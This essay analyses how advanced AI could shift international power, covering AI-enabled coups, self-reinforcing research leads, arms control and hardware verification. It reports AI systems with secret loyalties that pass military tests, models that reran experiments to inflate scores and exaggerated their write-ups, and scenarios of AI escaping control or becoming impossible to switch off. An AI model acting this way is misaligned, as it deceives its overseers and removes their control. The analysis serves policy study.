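Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak an illegal order or work slowly. Feldstein, in the earlier paper *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, describes loyalty as one of the problems that AI helps autocrats solve. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from rulers' dependence on others and let a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy.

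"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him or her. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which pass the army's tests and later turn against the government. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into military systems. Each makes the others easier. For example, people with exclusive access to the best AI can hide a secret loyalty from inspectors who have only weaker tools.

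All of this requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote, including machines that can fully replace soldiers. Armies don't yet have such machines, and the war in Ukraine still depends heavily on human operators. But concern about concentrated power has spread beyond researchers. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a transfer of power from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

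Wider access to AI guards against a coup because it takes away the plotters' advantage. If a parliament, the courts and rival companies have equally capable AI, they can look for secret loyalties, fix weaknesses plotters might use and work out the purpose of a suspicious order. Forethought recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties, and that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier.

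Buying from several suppliers helps only if the loyal forces can stop the disloyal ones. Suppose an army buys from four suppliers, and each independently has a 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. The chance that all four have done so is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one has is 34%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An army would therefore also need to ensure that no supplier's machines were strong enough to win alone.

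This conflicts with Hammond's argument less than it seems to, because he fears dangerous AI in everyone's hands and they fear it in the hands of very few. Sharing the strongest systems with a few dozen institutions that can check one another would reduce the danger of a coup without giving every criminal access. Publishing a model's weights gives access to far more people than this protection requires. The protection would also be incomplete, because companies may not have released their strongest systems, and a parliament with a copy of a model still needs enough compute to run it.

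### Which countries are most exposed?

The same technology could save one state and ruin another. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a change that strengthens the state can help a weak country become inclusive but push an inclusive one towards despotism. The table extends this reasoning to AI:

| Where a country starts | If AI helps the state more | If AI helps society more |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state | It may become inclusive | It becomes weaker still |
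| Inclusive state | It may become despotic | It may become weak |
| Despotic state | It stays despotic | It may become inclusive |

"Society" in the last column has to mean citizens who can organise for common purposes. If AI mostly helps gangs, a despotic state that weakens could break up rather than become freer.

Weak states are the most exposed to a loss of order. Armed groups already hold territory in many of them, as gangs do in much of Haiti's capital, and could immediately use any advantage AI gives them. Weak states also have less revenue to fall back on if tax receipts drop. If receipts fall by a quarter, a government that collected 40% of national income still collects 30%, while one that collected 10% collects 7.5%. Cheap AI could help weak governments with tax records and policing, but only if officials act on what it finds.

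Rich states that adapt slowly are more likely to decline in the way Hammond describes than to collapse. Their citizens might wait years for a court hearing and pay private companies for safety, with poorer people getting the worst service from both. The state would lose its monopoly of force only if those companies also started using force without its permission, and it would still have an army to stop them.

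A government that rushes AI into its army and civil service may avoid Hammond's slow decline but create the conditions for a coup. Davidson and colleagues worry that competition with a foreign rival could cause such haste. They think the danger of a coup is greatest where one AI project is far ahead of the others, or where armies deploy fully autonomous AI.

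## Would the struggle last, or would one actor win?

One actor could win the competition over AI if AI took over AI research and rivals couldn't copy the results. As far as outsiders can tell, neither condition holds in late 2026. AI speeds up research a great deal but can't yet do a whole research project well by itself, and open-weight models still trail the leading models by only months. For now, a long contest among several powers therefore looks more likely than a single winner. This could change quickly, and an attempt to win could also lead to war or to AI that nobody can control.

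### How a lead could feed itself

Most technological leads shrink because followers learn from the leader's successes and mistakes. AI may be an exception because it can help make better AI. A company can use its best model to write code and design experiments for building a better one, which then does the same work faster. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months if AI automates AI research. People who expect this often call it an *intelligence explosion*.

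Feedback of this kind doesn't always let the leader pull away. Suppose we can measure capability with a single number, and the leader stands at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9. If both grow at the same percentage rate, the leader stays 1.11 times as capable as the follower, however long they continue. To pull away, the leader has to grow at a higher percentage rate *because* it is ahead. A simple way to represent this is to let growth rise with the square of capability *A*:

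d*A*/d*t* = *A*²

An actor that is twice as capable then grows at twice the percentage rate. From a starting level *A*₀, capability at time *t* is:

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ / (1 − *A*₀*t*)

By *t* = 0.9, the leader is at 10 and the follower is at 4.7. By *t* = 0.99, they are at 100 and 8.3. At *t* = 1, the formula gives the leader infinite capability, which is impossible, so it can only apply until something else limits growth.

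If each discovery makes the next one harder, the follower may catch up instead. When growth rises with the square root of capability, the leader reaches 36 by *t* = 10 and the follower 35.4, so an 11% lead shrinks to less than 2%. Whether one actor wins therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, and nobody knows how strong it is for AI.

Money could create a second kind of feedback, since a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold at the time of writing in 2026. The squared formula would produce a rising growth rate, but the shift in revenue toward Anthropic is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a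 year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased, even if neither company's own growth rate rose.

### What helps the follower

Followers can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's outputs or steal its weights. The table shows both kinds of growth, then adds a follower that can copy everything the leader does after a delay of 0.05. Each pair lists the leader's capability first.

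| Time | Same percentage rate | Growth with the square | Growth with the square, plus copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.6 | 2.0 and 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 and 2.2 | 10 and 4.7 | 10 and 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 and 2.4 | 100 and 8.3 | 100 and 16.7 |

Copying doubles the follower's capability at *t* = 0.99, but the follower still has a sixth of the leader's capability. It would need to cut the delay to 0.01 to have half.

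A follower could remove the delay by stealing the leader's newest model. If it did so at *t* = 0.9, it would jump from 4.7 to 10 and match the leader. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, gives this view some support, because it copied an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. But the Soviet Union also had to build reactors to make plutonium, and the American monopoly lasted four years. A state that stole an AI model would similarly need chips to run it and to train its successor.

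Shared limits also help the follower. Suppose nobody can get past a capability of 20 without new chip factories, which take years to build. The leader reaches 20 at *t* = 0.95, when the follower is at 6.2. The follower reaches 20 by *t* = 1.06, which ends the lead unless the leader has already used it to do something decisive.

This works only if both face the same hardware limit. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022, so it may get further before reaching its limit. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether a fast follower would get most of AI's benefits or would lack the compute to catch up.

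Katzke and Futerman draw a similar conclusion about military power. They argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If capability improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

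METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

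However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, which would support the prediction of a single winner. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

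Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation would put full RSI less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

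A rival government might not notice such a change until late. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data on Anthropic's internal models make that hard to believe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

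Even a reliable finding that the pace of progress had doubled would not show that one company was going to win, because its competitors have AI that is nearly as good. If everyone's research speeds up equally, the leader is no more months ahead than before, although each month brings more progress. For a lead to reinforce itself, the leader's research must keep speeding up more than its rivals' does.

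### Can AI do the research alone?

AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. The steps it can't do still take time, as they do in weapons development. If coding and experiments take six months of a ten-month project, AI that did them instantly would still leave four months of work, making the project only 2.5 times as fast.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the whole process by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on an advanced chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

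On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from methods the model already had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Their write-ups also exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. A laboratory that relied on such work would need people to check all of it, which would use up some of the time saved.

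Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its result. This suggests that AI has trouble carrying out research ideas, not just thinking of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a wider test of office and research work at Epoch AI, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

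These results are compatible with METR's, because METR measured how fast a company was improving with people and AI working together, while Epoch AI measured what AI could do alone. The October test compared the models with only one human invention, and leading laboratories can give their models far more computing power than the test did. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is therefore good evidence that AI could not run AI research alone in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

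### From the strongest state to a singleton

One actor can be far ahead of all the others without ruling them, so even a unipolar world is anarchic. Bostrom calls a world order a *singleton* if it has a single decision-making authority at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own position. A singleton would end anarchy among states, and it could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI.

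In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the chance of a single winner depends on the gap in time between the leading projects and on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the leader is four months ahead and the transition takes two weeks, the leader will finish long before anyone else starts. If the transition takes ten years, several projects will go through it at almost the same time. The measured delays of three to seven months between closed and open-weight models would therefore matter a great deal in a very fast transition and little in a slow one.

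Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism implies that states would want to win such a contest, because a state that dominated the world would have nobody to fear. He thought global domination was almost impossible unless a state had such nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. His main reason was that armies struggle to conquer great powers across oceans. Maurizio Tinnirello's *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System* (2019) applies the theory to AI and global hegemony, the dominance of one state over all others. Rendall and colleagues cite this chapter for the idea that the winner could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

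For one actor to win, both of Mearsheimer's obstacles would have to disappear. An army of machines might make distant conquest easier, but if Fearon is right, well-protected nuclear weapons would still deter it. An actor able to conquer the others might also choose not to. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. That is only mildly reassuring, because the United States had few bombs at first and its public was tired of war. A state whose machines did the fighting would not need its citizens' enthusiasm.

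A singleton would also have to stop others from catching up. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Unless the winner watched or controlled that hardware everywhere, its monopoly would end and the struggle would resume.

### Why a race might have no winner

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could go wrong for the United States in three ways: China might win, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI. They consider losing control the worst because it could threaten human survival.

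Controlling AI is a problem because it may learn goals that its developers did not intend, and a capable system pursuing almost any goal would benefit from having more resources and not being switched off. Making AI safe takes extra work, and competitors who skip it can move faster, so the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues don't think disaster is inevitable, and they quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 judgement that extreme confidence either way was hard to justify.

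Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same danger to argue for racing. In 2024 he wrote that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use some of it to work on safety. That might not give it much time. In the growth example, the leader could pause for 0.11 units of time before the follower drew level, or 0.05 if the follower was copying. A three-month lead allows at most a three-month pause. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would make safety a priority.

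Katzke and Futerman argue that the plan has a deeper problem, because the very rapid growth that would give one state a decisive advantage would also make that state most likely to lose control of its AI. A government that expects an overwhelming lead therefore shouldn't also expect plenty of time to test what it has built.

A superintelligence that escaped control might become the singleton itself, but it could also create more competition. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, who suggests that such an AI could send copies of itself to weaker governments and promise to help them dominate the world. People and the AI might also face a security dilemma, in which each side has a reason to strike first because it fears the other is about to disable it.

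It isn't clear that both superpowers are racing to build superintelligence yet. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They blame American officials and companies for spreading the idea of a race. That idea can affect policy even if it is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a sudden breakthrough in AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

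### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues used 26 expert interviews to refine their eight scenarios, which they sort by how centralised AGI development is. The last column shows who holds power at the end of each scenario.

| Who develops AGI | Scenario | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several states, with America and its allies ahead |
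| Several actors | Cold War 2 | Two rival superpowers |
| Several actors | The Wild Frontier | Many states and non-state actors |
| Several actors | The Corked Bottle | The existing powers, under a treaty that the strongest evade |
| One leader | The New '90s | The United States |
| One leader | Authoritarian Advantage | China, as the leading power |
| One leader | The AGI Coup | A coalition of AI systems |
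| One leader | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Undecided, with a high risk of war |

In every scenario where several actors develop AGI, power ends up divided, but non-state actors hold much of it only in the Wild Frontier. Where one actor leads, only two of the four scenarios end with a dominant state. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is.

The New '90s requires the most to go right for the leader. In this scenario, foreign developers trail American ones by more than a year in creating AGI and by several years in using it. The United States depends much less on other countries for what it needs to build AI, and it keeps AGI under control and out of its rivals' hands. Current conditions are some way from this, since Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best public American ones, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

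In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China gains its lead by adopting AI faster, not by inventing it first. It sells surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad, replaces low-skilled workers with robots and controls the unrest that follows. AI also gives its leaders honest advice that officials are too afraid to give. Meanwhile, unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. China becomes the most influential country but doesn't govern the others, so the world remains anarchic.

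The AGI Coup scenario begins with a few companies rushing to automate AI research. Their systems learn to cooperate with one another and become so essential that people can't switch them off. RAND counts this as development by one leader, although several companies and several AIs take part. The result depends on the AIs cooperating. If they competed, people might lose control and power might still be split among many rival AIs.

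The scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing" shows how a lead in AI could fail to become dominance. In it, China sees the United States pulling ahead, fears permanent weakness and threatens Taiwan, much as fear of decline led Japan to war in 1941. Pavel and colleagues point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close economic ties with its rival, which might restrain it. The scenario also depends on control over chips being enough to stop a rival's progress. If it isn't, Pavel and colleagues think AGI would probably spread to many actors.

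## What could keep the competition within bounds?

Rivals with no government above them can still restrain themselves if they care enough about the future and quickly notice when one of them cheats. AI makes cheating hard to notice, so agreements to limit AI will probably be narrow and cover only a few leading states and companies. Small groups that already have capable models have little reason to join. Better defences work against these groups without their agreement, so the months before a new capability spreads are valuable for building those defences.

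### When does cooperation pay?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating. If the game continues, a cheater may lose the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose two states agree to limit their military AI. Each gets 3 points a round while both comply and 1 point a round after both abandon the agreement. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5 points for that round. Each complies until it sees the other cheat, and then never complies again.

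Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. If *w* is 0.5, a gain in the next round is worth half as much as the same gain now. Over the whole game, the two choices are worth:

complying: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

cheating: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

This assumes that the other state notices after one round. If cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, the cheater collects the payoff of 5 four times before being punished. The condition becomes *w*⁴ ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least 0.84.

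| Rounds before the other side reacts | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

AI belongs towards the bottom of this table. A secret training run can look like ordinary commercial work, and nobody outside a laboratory can see what the finished model can do. Keohane's institutions would help by revealing cheating sooner.

The example also assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. Suppose cheating has a probability *q* of giving the cheater a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round. If inspectors detect cheating after one round, the weight must be at least 0.5 / (1 − *q*) for a state to comply. If *q* is 25%, that is 0.67. If *q* is 50%, it is 1, and no state that prefers gains now to gains later will comply. A belief that the first state to build superintelligence wins everything can therefore ruin an agreement even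 if inspectors detect cheating quickly.

As an agreement gains members, cheating becomes more likely and harder to punish. If each member is 95% likely to comply in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two members, 60% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred. A member of a two-party agreement can respond to cheating by no longer complying, but ending a hundred-member agreement over one cheater also punishes the 99 who may have done nothing wrong. The members could punish only the cheater, for instance with sanctions, but sanctions are costly and each member would rather leave them to somebody else. A group planning a single attack may not care about later punishment at all.

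### When both sides share the danger

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough in AGI. Each addition makes the rivalry worse.

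Repetition therefore harms cooperation in Root's model, though it helps in the simpler example above. The results differ because repetition helps only if a cheater has something to fear in later rounds. If early gains give one side a lasting advantage, it has more to win from more rounds.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. The simpler example shows why this can happen. If an unrestrained race is worth −5 a round to each side instead of 1, the weight each side must place on future rounds for cooperation to hold falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If a state that cheats alone also endangers itself, so that cheating is worth 2 instead of 5, it does better to comply if the other side does. The game is then a stag hunt, and the remaining problem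 is whether each side trusts the other to comply.

This is a reason to study the dangers of AI jointly, since governments act on the risks they believe in. But both sides have to think they share the danger. A government that trusts its own engineers and fears only its rival's AI still sees a reason to race. Root's model also has only two main players. With a hundred, each might add so little to the total danger that stopping alone would seem pointless.

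### Restricting access

Denying others the technology is one way to keep the number of competitors small. Export controls on chips make it harder to train and run large models, and developers can refuse to sell access or publish weights. Unlike a treaty, these measures don't need the consent of those they restrict, and they can affect companies and criminals as well as states.

The main objection to controls is that open-weight models gain the same capabilities within months. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judge that American chip controls have not prevented China from reaching rough parity with the United States. Controls may still limit how many copies of a model a rival can run.

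Restrictions also become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to develop this year, and the cost falls by 80% each year. After four years, it would cost $160,000. At first a government would have to watch only a few large companies, but by then it would have to watch anyone who could afford a small group of servers. Nuclear controls have lasted longer because the material for a bomb is still hard to make.

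American policy has also worked both for and against the spread of AI. In February 2026 the United States offered its allies "sovereign AI technologies" at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Offering other countries AI of their own increases the number of capable actors, which the cutoff is supposed to limit.

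### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is the wrong approach, because it would require ever more intrusive surveillance as costs fall. She proposed making better use of what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In her view, governments and companies should spend that time preparing for a world in which almost anyone has the capability.

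Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos partly tested this idea. The company added another 150 organisations to its trusted partners in early June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Defenders had about five months from the model's announcement until an open-weight model showed similar cyber skills. An organisation with early access could finish repairing its software in time if the work took three months, but not if it took two years. Most organisations had no early access.

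A government can help by organising who gets a new model first. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for this. The government gets up to 30 days with a new model before the developer offers it to other trusted partners, who can then use it to protect critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

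The length of the government's early access matters because it uses up part of the delay before rivals catch up. If rivals match a model five months after its developer finishes it, 30 days for the government leaves other defenders about four months, while 90 days leaves them about two. If the company keeps the model to itself, defenders gain nothing from the delay unless someone tells them what capabilities to expect.

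Defence has a further advantage over threats and promises. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection that protective measures are mostly unconditional, so they don't depend on a rival believing what a government says it will do. Many of them also pose little or no threat to anyone else. However, a country has to pay for them in advance, and protecting most of its weak points may achieve little if an attacker can attack one of the others.

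Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach to competition between states. Their "rideout" strategy would make AI systems harder to disable, prepare the United States for rivals' new weapons, and leave its leaders with as many options as possible. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. A government can start building resilience without its rivals' cooperation, which mutual restraint requires.

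The main weakness of adaptation is that some defences take longer to build than the delay lasts. Five months is too short for hospitals to replace all their old computers or for a country to build vaccine factories. Toner's argument is therefore strongest for foreseeable threats, because people can start preparing before a model with the dangerous capability exists.

### Why AI resists arms control

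Arms control usually requires inspectors to check that a country is keeping its promises. Vaynman and Volpe argue that how well this works depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is part of the country's economy and armed forces.

Inspecting AI would expose many other secrets, because military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI and AI is used so widely. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the *dead zone* for arms control. Warships are fairly easy to tell from merchant ships, so inspectors don't have to look very closely. Nuclear technology can serve civilian or military purposes, but it occupies a narrow niche, so inspecting it exposes less. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

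AI may also bring other weapons into the dead zone. Warships have traditionally needed crew quarters, but if AI can steer a cargo ship and fire missiles from it, it may look like any other cargo ship. Armies can already convert civilian drones for war, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the conversion time from months to hours.

Governments can sometimes deliberately keep military and civilian technology apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground because their designers wanted to lift as much as possible. The silos were meant to protect the missiles from attack, but they also made the missiles easy to identify.

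### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an *AI cartel* to make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a form that people can check. States would then have less reason to assume the worst. The cartel would not directly limit what anyone could build, but states could later agree on limits.

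One proposal is for a small cartel to set standards for AI. Its proponents think a single country could not impose such rules, because too many others can develop AI. They also doubt that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough, since the European Union and private companies matter too. A cartel would have few enough members to coordinate but could influence many other countries, because those that wanted military AI or security guarantees from its members would have to follow its standards.

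The model for this is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for exporting nuclear technology. The group began partly to keep commercial competition fair and later became more concerned with the spread of weapons. India, which was outside the rules, could not buy sensitive technology from members until it obtained a disputed exemption in 2008.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe give three examples of such motives:

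- **Higher prices.** Wood with a Forest Stewardship Council certificate sells for more, and major retailers insist on it.
- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the country stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons.
- **Help from governments.** The Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from funding wars, relies on customs checks in 86 countries that no company could carry out by itself.

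An AI company that wants to sell to armed forces could have all three motives. But they are much weaker for a company that publishes its models for free, and they don't apply to a group that has already downloaded such a model.

A more basic weakness of watermarks is that, although a marked system is probably military, an unmarked one may be either civilian or a military system whose state is cheating. To find out which, inspectors would need the access that the dead zone makes unacceptable. Vaynman and Volpe reply that if states adopt the standards early, removing the markers later will be costly and technically difficult. That may be true of special hardware, but software is easier to change.

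The chance to adopt standards early may also be passing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). As armies rely more on ordinary commercial models, there is less difference between military and civilian AI.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel could work only if nobody could keep a lead secret for long and the gain from cheating were small, as in the repeated game. They wrote in 2025 that commercial pressure would keep breakthroughs fairly public. That prediction looks less safe now that METR has found Anthropic's progress speeding up and the company has withheld much of the evidence. A cartel could also protect its members from new competitors, which would give them a commercial reason to support rules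 that did little for safety.

### Can chips do the checking?

If inspectors can't examine AI models without learning secrets, they might be able to use the hardware to check a few agreed facts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor, protected by a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm what the chip has been used for, or enforce rules about what it may do, without revealing everything else.

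One proposed use is to guarantee a balance of power. For example, two rivals might agree on a maximum size for training runs and use chips designed to block larger ones. Each would then know that the other was not secretly exceeding the limit. In the repeated game, such chips would shorten the time before a cheater is caught, or make some kinds of cheating impossible.

Rivals would first have to trust the chips. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a Chinese government would be unlikely to rely on an American design without checking it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design a chip together, or give each device two security processors, one from each bloc. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs didn't match. This would be more practical in a world with two blocs than in one with many powers.

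Factories would also need constant oversight. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, staff from each major bloc and detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody sneaks *n* compromised chips into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised chip is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 1,000, and over 99.99% if there are 10,000. The sample would therefore likely catch a state that wants a large secret data centre, but it would almost always miss a spy who needs one compromised chip to steal a model. Other safeguards, such as assigning chips to customers at random, would have to make such theft harder.

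Aarne and Petrie admit that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of computing power outside the system. They think this is acceptable because the most powerful models, which need far more, are likely to pose the greatest risks to international security. That is reasonable for a contest between states, but less reassuring about small groups, which can do serious harm with a model that is months behind the frontier.

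Governments might also fear the guarantees, because a flaw in the licensing system could let one bloc restrict another's chips. After the American cutoff of June 2026, few governments would dismiss that possibility. An agreement would also have to account for the powerful chips that people already own, which lack the added processor.

### Treaties and forums

Governments can discuss AI in many forums. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a United Nations report that found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but no comprehensive global framework. Only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important forums. Companies and campaign groups attend many of the meetings, but states still set the agenda and decide what to do about the results.

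Most of these agreements are *soft law*, which means they state principles but aren't legally binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is a regional law. Countries have also struggled to agree on rules for autonomous weapons during a decade of talks. Soft law can still be useful if it gives officials common definitions and a habit of talking to one another, but it can't do much to stop a government that thinks its security depends on breaking the agreement.

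International summits have also moved away from safety. The declaration from the first, in Britain in 2023, had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety and fair access. The declaration from New Delhi in 2026 stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. At that summit the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 agreed in September, opens with productivity, factories and economic growth.

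Foreign policy experts don't expect AI governance to become much more coherent. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, over 80% of respondents rated its likely coherence in 2035 below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 52% rated it below 30. The average was 32. Respondents agreed about this far more than about how widely frontier AI would spread.

More than 70% of respondents thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. For a treaty, this is almost true by definition. The result for an accident is more useful, because it suggests that governments should work out in advance what they would want to agree on after an accident. 43% also thought a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, perhaps because they had Cold War arms control in mind. Some states might therefore see a treaty as a way to keep them behind.

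Weak coherence doesn't rule out useful agreements between a few countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes them simply as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits.

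Before a meeting planned for Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

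### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord had no dates until the companies and the government agreed on some in early December.

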